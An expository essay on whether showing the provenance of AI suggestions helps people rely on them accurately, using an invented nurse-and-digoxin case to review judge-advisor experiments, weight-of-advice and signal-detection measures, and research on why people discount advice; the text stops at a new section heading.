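# Does showing where an AI suggestion comes from help people rely on it accurately?

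## What it means to show where an AI suggestion comes from

Software that advises people often shows something about where its advice came from. A medical record system names the rule behind an alert, and a chatbot lists web pages under its answer. This information is called provenance. It can be a suggestion's author, its sources, the reasons for it, or its trigger, meaning the input, rule or component whose presence caused the system to make it. *PROV DM*, a W3C web standard for recording provenance, defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which people can use to assess the thing's quality, reliability or trustworthiness. It is uncertain whether provenance helps people assess AI suggestions. Once they can see where suggestions come from, they might follow the good ones more and the bad ones less, or they might just follow all of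 them more.

Take an invented case. A nurse is about to give a patient digoxin, a heart drug that the kidneys clear and that turns toxic if it builds up in the body. The order is for 250 micrograms a day, and the hospital's software proposes 125. The nurse can take the proposal to the prescriber or give the dose as ordered. The screen could carry the proposal in any of five forms:

- the bare line, "Reduce digoxin to 125 micrograms a day"
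- the line with its author: "Suggested by the hospital's dosing model"
- the line with links to the drug's labelling and to the hospital's guideline on kidney disease
- the line with a written reason: "This patient's kidneys are clearing digoxin slowly, so the present dose may build up to a toxic level"
- the line with its trigger: "Kidney test result above the limit"

With the bare line, the nurse can only compare the proposal with what they already know about the drug and the patient.

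People who know the source of a suggestion can consider that source's track record. Knowing that a dosing model is right nine times in ten, or that a suggestion came from the ward pharmacist rather than software, gives a nurse a sensible starting point for deciding how much to rely on it. But the model's name appears on every suggestion it makes, so the name doesn't help the nurse identify the one in ten that is wrong.

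Sources let the nurse check the suggestion against something outside the system. The nurse may find that the cited guideline is out of date, was written for children, or gives a different dose. Language models also sometimes invent citations or misstate what the cited work contains, as Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaperTrail*. Researchers who evaluate citations therefore check whether each statement in an answer has a citation and whether the cited passage is enough to support the statement. A nurse can do the same but has to open the link to do it.

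Written reasons set out steps, so a reader may be able to spot a false one. A nurse who knows that this patient's kidneys are fine can use the reason above to spot the error. The reason doesn't help a nurse who can't check that step, and the reasons given for a wrong dose can be just as fluent as those given for a right one.

The trigger points to one fact about the patient, and the nurse may know something about it, for example that the laboratory took the sample before the patient received fluids, or mixed up two patients. This kind of display is much older than language models. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, describes software that flags a low potassium level when a clinician prescribes digoxin, which is close to the invented example. However, the nurse learns from the trigger only that the result crossed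 a limit, not whether the limit is a good one or which other facts the software ignored.

Provenance can also include where the model itself came from. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite a classification for language models that covers who made the model, its structure, its training data, and the external documents behind an answer. In medicine, the FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind a system so that clinicians can judge whether those data represent their own patients.

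### Why the answer is right, and why the system gave it

A nurse who asks why the digoxin dose should be lowered may want to know why 125 micrograms is right for this patient or why the software proposed it. These questions can have different answers. Suppose a language model proposed 125 because most of the digoxin orders in its training data were for 125, and then wrote a paragraph justifying the dose by kidney function. The pharmacology is sound and the dose may well be correct, but kidney function did not influence the model's proposal.

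In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either property without the other. They call it dangerous to treat the two as the same, and think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

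*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Whether the explanation faithfully reflects how the AI reached that answer is largely irrelevant. In the paper's example, an AI reports that a maze has a path from entrance to exit. Given only that report, a person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also highlights a path, the person can trace it in seconds, and it doesn't matter how the AI found it. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. They concede that most tasks are not like this. For example, no explanation can let someone verify that a defendant will reoffend.

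Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reach a related conclusion more formally in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. Let *f* be the function that gives the right answer for each case *X*, and *g* the function the system computes. The system is in error exactly where *f*(*X*) ≠ *g*(*X*). Most explanations derive from *g*, so someone who studies them may learn to predict the system's outputs very well without knowing which are wrong, because that also requires some understanding of *f*. Chen and colleagues prove that without assumptions about what people already know or intuit about the task, explanations can improve their understanding of *g* but not of *f* or of the errors. On the ward, "Kidney test result above the limit" accurately describes *g*, but a nurse who doesn't know that the sample was bad will think the rule is working as designed and miss the mistake.

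In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) describe a hypothetical model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then reveals that the model does much better on some kinds of case than on others. Its overall accuracy has not changed, but the user can now anticipate when it will be right. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct means knowing the patterns that distinguish its correct cases from its incorrect ones, which is different from believing in its general performance.

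I doubt the conflict is deep.

Someone had to compare the model's outputs with right answers to find out where it does well, so the explanation already included knowledge of *f*. An account of how an output arose can expose an error, provided that the user or a record of past mistakes supplies knowledge of the task.

### Trust and reliance

A display can change people's trust in an AI without changing their reliance on it, or the other way round. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give the field's standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the advice, adjusting towards it or rejecting it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions only if circumstances allow. For example,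 a nurse may trust the dosing model but have no time to open it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, mention the reverse case, in which people have to rely on a system they distrust. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, so a higher trust score is weak evidence about what people will do.

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Older work on automation calls them misuse and disuse, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

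Calibrated reliance means relying on advice more in the cases where it is more likely to be right. A nurse who accepts nine in ten proposals from a model that is right nine times in ten has matched their overall acceptance rate to the model's overall accuracy, but may still be rejecting correct proposals and accepting wrong ones. Lee and See use a separate term, resolution, for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and calibrated reliance needs high resolution.

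Much of the evidence on this comes from the judge-advisor experiment, in which a person, the judge, makes a first estimate or decision, sees an advisor's, and then gives a final answer. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that this closely resembles AI-assisted decision-making, where the system advises and a human remains responsible for the decision. Recording the first answer helps researchers tell whether the advice changed the judge's mind. If the nurse first chose 250 micrograms and then switched to the software's 125, the advice probably caused the change, whereas researchers could learn almost nothing about reliance from a nurse who had already chosen 125. For numerical estimates, they can express the size of the shift as a weight of advice.

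### The case for provenance

People who favour showing provenance seldom spell out the argument. It needs at least five premises:

1. People misjudge AI advice partly because they cannot see its grounds.
2. What the display shows differs between right and wrong suggestions.
3. People look at it.
4. They can assess what they see.
5. They act on the assessment.

If people misjudge advice for another reason, such as egocentric discounting (the habit of favouring one's own estimate over better advice), then showing the grounds may not help. A display is diagnostic if it differs between right and wrong suggestions. A kidney result may be diagnostic, but the dosing model's name is not, because it is the same for all of that model's proposals. Looking at the grounds takes time and, as the argument from *f* and *g* implies, assessing them takes knowledge. A nurse who suspects an error still has to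 phone the prescriber.

The display prevents an error only if every premise holds, so modest losses at each one compound. Suppose the display contains a clue to half of the wrong suggestions that the nurse would otherwise accept. If the nurse looks 60% of the time, reads the clue correctly 70% of the time and acts on it 80% of the time, each independently of the others, the display prevents 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 17%, of those errors. These figures are invented, but none is especially pessimistic.

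US law already contains a version of the argument. Under a 2016 statute, software that supports clinical decisions is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that the software is intended to let health care professionals, including nurses, independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA recommends that software meet this criterion by providing a plain-language account of its inputs, logic, underlying data and validation studies, and by flagging missing or corrupted data for the current patient.

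The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions, reasoning that clinicians are unlikely to have time to review anything, and it warns against information overload. It also describes automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because nothing prompted them. But the criterion concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, and the FDA mentions usability testing only as something developers may need in some cases. A product could therefore apparently qualify without evidence that clinicians catch more errors when they use it.

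### The rival account

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, question whether people look and assess at all. They write that most explainable systems implicitly assume people will engage analytically with each explanation, but this takes effort, which people avoid. Instead, people seem to form a rough view of the system's overall competence and treat the explanation as "a general signal of competence". On this account, the nurse thinks better of the software just from seeing links under the digoxin proposal, even without opening them, and accepts more of its proposals, including wrong ones.

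Trusting advice more because it comes with references can be reasonable. A human advisor who gives references has usually done some work, so they are a fair sign of care. But when software attaches references to everything it produces, with almost no effort, their presence doesn't help people tell which suggestions are right.

Average accuracy will not separate the two accounts. Suppose the software makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are right, and suppose that whenever the nurse rejects a wrong one the original dose was correct. These invented figures show how both accounts could produce the same improvement:

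| | Right proposals accepted (of 80) | Wrong proposals accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare proposals | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| With provenance, if the case for it holds | 66 | 8 | 78 |
| With provenance, if the rival account holds | 74 | 16 | 78 |

The gain in the last row arises only because the software is right more often than not. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) generalizes this using a model from signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a person can tell right advice from wrong and how readily they take advice of any kind. Taking more advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, even if the person gets no better at telling right advice from wrong, but it can worsen results when the person is more accurate.

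The most important measure is how often people accept right and wrong suggestions, counted separately. If showing the source helps people rely on suggestions accurately, they should accept fewer wrong ones, whereas under the rival account they should accept more suggestions of both kinds. The comparison has to be with suggestions shown without a source, because *Does More Advice Help?* reports that people often already have some sense of how good the advice they receive is.

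Experimenters can also replace the guideline with an irrelevant document. If acceptance rises just as much, the guideline's content did not cause the rise. Records of who opened the links help too, because a rise in acceptance among people who never opened them can hardly come from the linked text. That evidence is weaker, since people who open links may differ in other ways from people who do not.

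Higher trust scores are consistent with either account, and so is a nurse's sincere report that the sources were helpful. Other effects are also possible. A display might make people warier of every suggestion, which would reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. Or it might improve a specialist's judgement while only reassuring a novice.

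## Telling calibrated reliance from a general rise in trust

Researchers use different methods to tell better judgement from a general readiness to accept advice, depending on whether people are estimating a number or choosing between options.

### Estimating a number

In a judge-advisor experiment with numerical answers,

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

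*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a judge who starts at 150, receives advice of 163 and settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 units towards the advice, so the advice has a weight of 0.38. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it outright.

The weight doesn't show whether moving made the judge's estimate more accurate. If the true answer is 160, this judge has halved their error from 10 to 5, but if it is 145, they have doubled it from 5 to 10.

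The same average weight on advice can also come from different patterns of reliance. Mean weights commonly fall between 0.2 and 0.3, according to Himmelstein and Budescu, but individual weights cluster at 0 (ignoring the advice), at 1 (adopting it) and somewhere in the middle (compromising). A display that raises the mean from 0.2 to 0.3 may have shifted everyone slightly, or led one person in ten to adopt advice they would otherwise have ignored. When Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an earlier study in which people gave extra weight to advice from an algorithm, they traced the effect to the quick initial choice between ignoring, adopting and compromising, not to how far the compromisers moved.

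To say that people use too little advice, researchers need to know how much they ought to use. Suppose that the judge's errors and the advisor's are independent, and that neither person tends to guess too high or too low. Let *J* be the variance of the judge's errors (their average squared size) and *A* the variance of the advisor's. If the judge gives the advice a weight of *w*, the final estimate has an error variance of

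(1 − *w*)²*J* + *w*²*A*

This is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − *w*)*J* + 2*wA*, equals zero, which gives

*w* = *J* / (*J* + *A*)

So the best weight for the advice is the judge's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the same formula by finding the true value that makes the two estimates most likely. In its example, the judge's error variance is three times the advisor's, and the best weight is 0.75. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. Researchers therefore regard the weight of 0.2 to 0.3 that people usually give advice as egocentric discounting when judge and advisor come from the same population.

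Whether it helps to get people to use more advice depends on how much the quality of the advice varies. For example, a judge's errors might have a standard deviation of 20, so that *J* is 400. Half the advice is good, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10, and half is poor, with a standard deviation of 40. The best weights are 400/500, or 0.8, for the good advice and 400/2,000, or 0.2, for the poor advice.

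| Weight on good advice | Weight on poor advice | Mean weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 272.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 312.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 200 |

A judge who raises the weight on every piece of advice from 0.3 to 0.5 does worse than before. The best weights also average 0.5, so an experimenter who reports only that a display raised the mean weight from 0.3 to 0.5 has not shown whether people used the advice as well as possible or worse than before.

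The best single weight for this judge is 0.32, with a mean squared error of 272. A judge already using a weight of 0.3 would therefore gain almost nothing by trusting the advisor more or less in general. To reduce the error from 272 to 200, the judge has to tell good advice from poor.

People don't have to match the weight they give advice to its quality very precisely to benefit from doing so. Bednarik and Schultze consider a judge who overrates their own accuracy relative to the advisor's by a factor of three. The judge in the example would then give the good advice a weight of about 0.57 and the poor advice about 0.08, with a mean squared error of about 228. This judge underuses all the advice but still has a lower error than anyone who applies a single weight throughout.

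A general rise in trust helps when the advice is uniformly decent. If the advice's errors always had a standard deviation of 20, the same as the judge's, raising the weight on advice from 0.3 to 0.5 would cut the mean squared error from 232 to 200.

All of this assumes independent errors, and a person and an AI may well make the same mistakes, for example because both relied on the same bad laboratory result. If *C* is the covariance of their errors, the best weight becomes

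*w* = (*J* − *C*) / (*J* + *A* − 2*C*)

With a correlation of 0.5 in the example, the best weights are 1 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, so the judge should adopt the good advice and ignore the poor advice. The mean squared error with the good advice is then 250 rather than 200, because the two estimates partly repeat each other. A bias that both parties share is worse, since no weighting removes it. Provenance could help here, though its advocates seldom mention this use. A nurse who took a dose from a guideline and then sees the software cite the same guideline learns that the software's agreement is weak confirmation.

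### Choosing between two options

When the choice is between two options, each suggestion has one of four outcomes. The person can follow correct advice, override correct advice (underreliance), follow wrong advice (overreliance), or override wrong advice.

Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are right, *r* the share of right suggestions that people accept, and *q* the share of wrong ones that they accept. Their accuracy is then *pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Now suppose a display makes people accept 10 percentage points more of everything. They gain 10*p* points from the right suggestions and lose 10(1 − *p*) points on the wrong ones, so their accuracy changes by

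10 × (2*p* − 1) points

If the AI is right 80% of the time, people's accuracy rises by 6 points, although they have become no better at spotting its mistakes. If it is right half the time, their accuracy stays the same, and if it is right 40% of the time, their accuracy falls by 2 points. An experimenter can therefore make almost any persuasive display look useful by pairing it with a good enough AI.

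The overall acceptance rate doesn't measure calibrated reliance on its own either. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) consider an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten. They show that a person who follows seven of its ten suggestions can score anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which seven they follow. They also show that someone who overrides a strong AI often enough will always do worse than the AI alone. If the AI is right 90% of the time, anyone who follows fewer than 80% of its suggestions will do worse, however well they choose which to override.

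Signal detection theory combines the two acceptance rates into one number for discrimination and another for general readiness. Imagine that each suggestion leaves the person with an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right suggestions make a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The person accepts whatever passes some threshold. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions that right and wrong suggestions make, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The formulas are

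*d′* = *z*(*r*) − *z*(*q*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*r*) + *z*(*q*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is about 0.84. A *d′* of 0 means that the person accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often. A negative *c* indicates a leaning towards acceptance.

Suppose people shown bare suggestions accept 70% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Two displays each raise acceptance of right suggestions to 80%:

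| | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | *d′* | *c* | Accuracy if AI is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if AI is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare suggestions | 70% | 50% | 0.52 | −0.26 | 66% | 60% |
| First display | 80% | 62% | 0.54 | −0.57 | 72% | 59% |
| Second display | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 76% | 70% |

The first display lowered people's threshold for accepting suggestions but did not change their discrimination between correct and incorrect ones. The second doubled discrimination and barely changed the threshold. Both displays appear to work with the more accurate AI, but only the second appears to work with the less accurate one.

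The first display also narrows the gap between the two acceptance rates from 20 points to 18. The gap has to shrink as people accept more of everything and both rates approach 100%, so a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean worse discrimination. *d′* corrects for this, but it assumes that impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. It is also unstable when a participant has judged only a few wrong suggestions, since accepting all or none of them gives an infinite value.

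In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. One group worked alone, another saw an AI recommendation, and a third saw a recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. The recommendations were right 70% of the time. Accuracy and *d′* did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. Their criterion, or threshold for saying yes, was 0.19 lower than that of people working alone if they saw only a recommendation, and 0.34 lower if they also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty.

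However, Benk and Miller's *d′* measures how well people detected themes, not how well they told right advice from wrong. Each person made only ten decisions in the test phase, so a modest difference in *d′* could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment is good evidence that an interface can change people's thresholds without changing their accuracy, but weaker evidence that the explanations left discrimination unchanged.

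A lower threshold for accepting advice isn't always a mistake. *Beyond AI advice* includes data on spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. People would have done better on this task by simply taking more of the AI's advice. They would also have accepted more of the AI's errors, which matters more if their job is to catch errors than if it is to be right on average.

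### Taking account of the first answer

Even separate acceptance rates can mislead, because they include suggestions that match what the person had already chosen.

Suppose the nurse has to choose between two doses and writes down a choice before seeing each proposal. Of 100 proposals, 80 are right. The nurse had already chosen the right dose in 60 of those cases, and switches to it in 5 of the other 20. Of the 20 wrong proposals, the nurse had already chosen the same wrong dose in 5, and switches to it in 3 of the other 15. The nurse's final choices matched 81% of the right proposals and 40% of the wrong ones, which gives a respectable *d′* of 1.1. When the nurse's first choice differed from the proposal, the nurse switched to 25% of the right proposals and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives a *d′* of about 0.2. Nearly all of the nurse's apparent skill at judging the software therefore came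 from knowing the drug.

This is why many researchers count only initial disagreements. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the four possibilities:

| | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps their first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right, first answer wrong | Correct AI reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Advice wrong, first answer right | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

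Two rates summarise the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the top row where the person switches, and relative self-reliance is the share in the bottom row where they keep their answer. The nurse's rates are 25% and 80%. A display that improves calibration should raise at least one rate without lowering the other, whereas a general rise in trust raises the first and lowers the second. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that Schemmer and colleagues, who proposed the two rates, found that explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance.

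The invented nurse is close to the real average. *Beyond AI advice* pooled more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake video detection. People who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The formulas above give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6 for these averages, so people were slightly able to tell right advice from wrong and mostly kept their own answer. In the 16 conditions where the AI also gave explanations, the researchers found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination or greater readiness to accept advice.

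Some of those figures are estimates. When a study had not recorded people's first answers, the researchers inferred how often people switched answers by comparing those who saw the advice with others who had not.

Asking for a first answer also changes the task. People may cling to that answer, and Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many workplaces nobody makes an independent decision before the AI's recommendation appears. Experimenters who want to reproduce those conditions can show the advice from the start and randomly assign people to different displays. Knowledge of the task should then be about equal across groups, so a difference in *d′* between them is still informative, even though the size of *d′* in any one group does not measure skill at judging advice.

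These counts also judge people by results. Suppose in one case the nurse has a 60% chance of being right and the software 90%. The nurse should follow the software, but one time in ten it will be wrong, and the researcher may record overreliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition cannot distinguish a sound choice like this from a bad one. They compare participants with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right. They then calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if forced to follow the AI as often as the participants did. Any resulting loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. The rest of the participants' shortfall comes from following it in the wrong cases, which the researchers call discrimination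 loss.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved performance, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, which explanations did not significantly reduce. Telling these participants to trust the AI less would therefore have barely improved their performance.

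The size of that loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker could have known. Guo and colleagues based their main results on a generous benchmark that treats the outcomes in the data as predictable, which makes real people look worse. They report that a less generous benchmark led to the same conclusions.

### What an adequate experiment needs

The experimenter has to know which suggestions were right. This was possible for several of the medical data sets in *Beyond AI advice* because laboratory examination of tissue had settled each diagnosis. It is harder when a language model drafts a plan or a summary, which may have no single correct version.

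An experiment also needs enough wrong advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, the AI was wrong and the person initially right in only about 13% of cases, and these are the cases that show whether people resist bad advice. A participant who makes 20 decisions meets two or three of them. Suppose a display cuts the rate at which people give in to such advice from 20% to 10%. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level requires about 200 of these cases per condition, or about 1,500 decisions. Detecting a smaller fall, from 20% to 15%, takes about 7,000 decisions per condition. The true requirement is higher because decisions by the same person are not independent. An experiment that finds no significant change in overreliance may therefore have had too few of these cases to detect one.

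Experimenters can make the AI wrong more often, but this changes how much people rely on it. Schoeffer and colleagues cite research in which people quickly came to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-relied on unreliable automation. A display that helps people catch mistakes when the AI is wrong 30% of the time might therefore help little when it is wrong 2% of the time, because hardly anyone would be looking for mistakes.

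The comparison group should see the same suggestions without provenance. Comparing people who see explained advice with people who see no advice mixes the effect of the explanation with that of the advice. Benk and Miller included both a group with no AI and a group that saw recommendations alone, so they could separate the two effects.

Another group should see irrelevant or false provenance. Lai and Tan did this in the hotel review experiment by showing some participants the AI's verdict with a random heatmap. Others saw the verdict alone or with a heatmap of the words that had influenced it. In Guo and colleagues' ranking, participants accepted the AI's verdict least often when it appeared alone, more often with the random heatmap, and most often with the real one. So part of the real heatmap's effect probably came from simply showing a heatmap.

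With false provenance, the software cites a guideline that gives a different dose from the one it proposes, so a nurse who reads the guideline should become less likely to accept the proposal. If nurses accept it as often as they do when the guideline supports the dose, they are either not reading the guideline or not acting on it. The experimenter can try to find out which by checking which links they opened and asking them what they read.

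### What researchers measure now

A questionnaire at the end of an experiment can't show calibration, because it records one opinion of the whole system and calibration is about differences between cases. Two people may both rate their trust at 5 out of 7, even though one accepted the AI's good suggestions and the other accepted its bad ones. Ratings can also rise for the wrong reason. Raees and Papangelis observe that people may report high trust in a system because it agrees with them.

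Self-reports are more useful when researchers can check them against the facts. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly, and the researchers subtracted the true number to see who was overconfident. An experimenter could likewise ask people how likely each suggestion is to be correct and see whether the correct suggestions received higher ratings.

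Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review covers 22 studies, selected from 729 search results, that were published since 2018 and measured what people did with good and bad AI advice. The most common measure was still the accuracy of final decisions, which 16 studies reported. Thirteen measured overreliance, but only eight measured underreliance. A study that measured only overreliance could mistake a display that made people suspicious of everything for a success, because that display would reduce overreliance. Ten studies used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance, measures that date only from 2023. In at least one experiment, 20 of the 22 studies asked participants for a first answer before showing them the AI's advice.

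These 22 studies are probably the better ones in the field, since Raees and Papangelis left out those that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching. Even so, they found little consensus among the 22 on how to define or measure appropriate reliance. About half counted following correct advice as appropriate even if the person had already chosen the same answer. Half considered only cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI. Two studies used a third approach and assessed whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision.

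The formulas vary too. In the review's appendix, the overreliance rate is the number of times people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, divided by all initial disagreements. That rate falls if the AI makes fewer mistakes, even when people are just as likely to accept each one. Relative self-reliance avoids this problem because it counts only cases where the AI was wrong and the person was right. Two studies could therefore report similar overreliance rates for groups that differ greatly in how well they resist wrong advice.

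Twenty of the studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis list seven studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made reliance worse and six in which it had no clear effect, with some studies listed in more than one group. The interventions included explanations, second opinions and exercises that made people think before accepting advice, so these counts don't measure how well showing provenance works.

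## Do an advisor's reasons change how much people weight advice?

The first premise in the case for provenance is that people misjudge AI advice partly because they cannot see the grounds for it. Psychologists had proposed a similar explanation for how people treat advice from each other. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger attributed egocentric discounting, the tendency to give one's own opinion more weight than an advisor's, to people knowing their own reasons but not the advisor's. If people weight each opinion by the evidence they can find for it, they will usually favour their own, even when the advisor knows just as much. For example, someone who thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 may half remember a lesson about steamships, but gets only a date from the advisor.

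If this is right, people should give more weight to an advisor who explains, and perhaps to software that does. Most of the experiments were not designed to test whether explanations also make people better at telling good advice from bad.

### Why people discount advice

The reasons account rests largely on experiments in which participants never saw an advisor's reasons. In one, reported in *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. For each event, they then saw their answer beside another student's, drawn at random by computer from a pool of 50, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

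The advisors were slightly more accurate than the judges, with a mean error of 50 years compared with 56. Even so, the judges gave the advice a mean weight of only 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weights would have averaged 0.44.

The half of the students who knew more history gave the advice a weight of 0.20, and the other half gave it 0.33. Yaniv sees this as evidence for the reasons account, because people who know more can recall more support for their own answer. But people who make smaller errors should give advice less weight anyway, so the same pattern would appear if the students had a fair idea of how good they were at history.

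Discounting advice also made these students' estimates only slightly less accurate. Yaniv calculated that if they had given every piece of advice 0.17 more weight, the mean error would have fallen from 38.9 to 37.8 years in the better-informed half and from 50.7 to 48.1 years in the other half. The improvement was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all, so a display that only raised the weight on all advice would have improved their estimates very little.

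There are at least three other explanations of discounting. Tzioti, in *Let Me Give You a Piece of Advice* (2010), describes two. One is anchoring, in which people start from their own estimate and adjust too little for what they learn next. The other is an egocentric bias, a belief that one is a better judge than other people. The third explanation is that discounting is sensible caution. Jaquiery, in the thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, concedes that people in these experiments would do better if they took more advice, but they may bring habits into the laboratory from everyday life, where being too trusting can end very badly.

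These explanations lead to different expectations about what reasons would do:

| Why people underweight advice | If the advisor gives reasons | What might work without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| They don't know the advisor's reasons | Weight rises, most of all for good reasons | Making people less sure of their own reasons |
| They adjust too little from their first estimate | Little change | Showing the advice before they form an estimate |
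| They think they are better judges | Little change, unless the reasons reveal superior knowledge | Proof that the advisor has the better record |
| They are wary of being misled | Weight rises if the reasons make the advisor seem honest and competent | Evidence that the advisor shares their interests |

A rise in weight would therefore count against anchoring as the whole story, but it would fit both missing reasons and wariness.

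Yaniv rejects the self-serving explanation because people adjust how much weight they give advice to their own knowledge and to the quality of the advice. This doesn't rule out that explanation, because people can be sensitive to quality and still think too highly of themselves. The judge in Bednarik and Schultze's example overrated their own accuracy threefold but still gave good advice far more weight than poor advice. Yaniv argues more convincingly against a different motive, the wish to stick to a past decision, because the students answered privately on a computer, with money at stake for accuracy and nobody to justify themselves to.

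Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, compared two of the explanations, missing reasons and egocentric belief. Participants tended to average when combining other people's estimates, but when revising their own estimate after seeing another person's, they often ignored the advice, even though they had received identical feedback about the accuracy of past judgements. Soll and Mannes concluded that neither explanation adequately accounts for the extra weight people give their own estimates.

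This result is some evidence against the first premise. If missing reasons caused most of the discounting, supplying them should remove most of it. But missing reasons could still cause some of it, so supplying them could help somewhat.

People can also use advice well without any reasons if they haven't already formed an opinion. In *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel asked participants to estimate the calories in foods using other people's opinions. Only some participants could form their own estimate first. Those who couldn't were more accurate because they weighted the opinions they received without bias, while the others stuck to their first answer. Anchoring explains this at least as well as missing reasons does. The result also suggests that when advice appears may affect how much people discount it more than what accompanies it does. However, a nurse who sees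 the software's suggested dose first may never work out their own.

In an online exchange about that study, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier suggested that two of the explanations are compatible. People may discount advice because they lack the reasons behind it, and the habit may have evolved because of the danger of being misled. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel proposed promising advisors a bonus that depends on how well the judge does. If distrust is the cause, the discounting should then vanish. Mercier thought this would be a great experiment but not a decisive one, because human minds may not be equipped for the rare case in which two people's interests coincide perfectly. His reply makes the evolutionary explanation compatible with either result, so the experiment could not refute it.

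An experiment in Jaquiery's chapter gives more direct evidence that wariness affects weights. Participants dated events with help from two advisors. They read that one would give the best advice possible and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them. In fact, the software generated both advisors' advice in the same way. Participants rated each piece of advice for honesty before using it. Even when they rated advice as honest, they gave it a weight of 0.67 if it came from the supposedly honest advisor and 0.48 if it came from the other.

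This comparison rests on only 15 people, although an earlier study with the same design produced the same results. The advice was typically off by about 8 years, whoever it came from, while the participants' own first estimates were off by about 19. The warning therefore led them to underuse advice that was much better than their own guesses. It changed how much they relied on the advice a good deal, although it contained no information about which advice was right.

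### Experiments that supplied reasons

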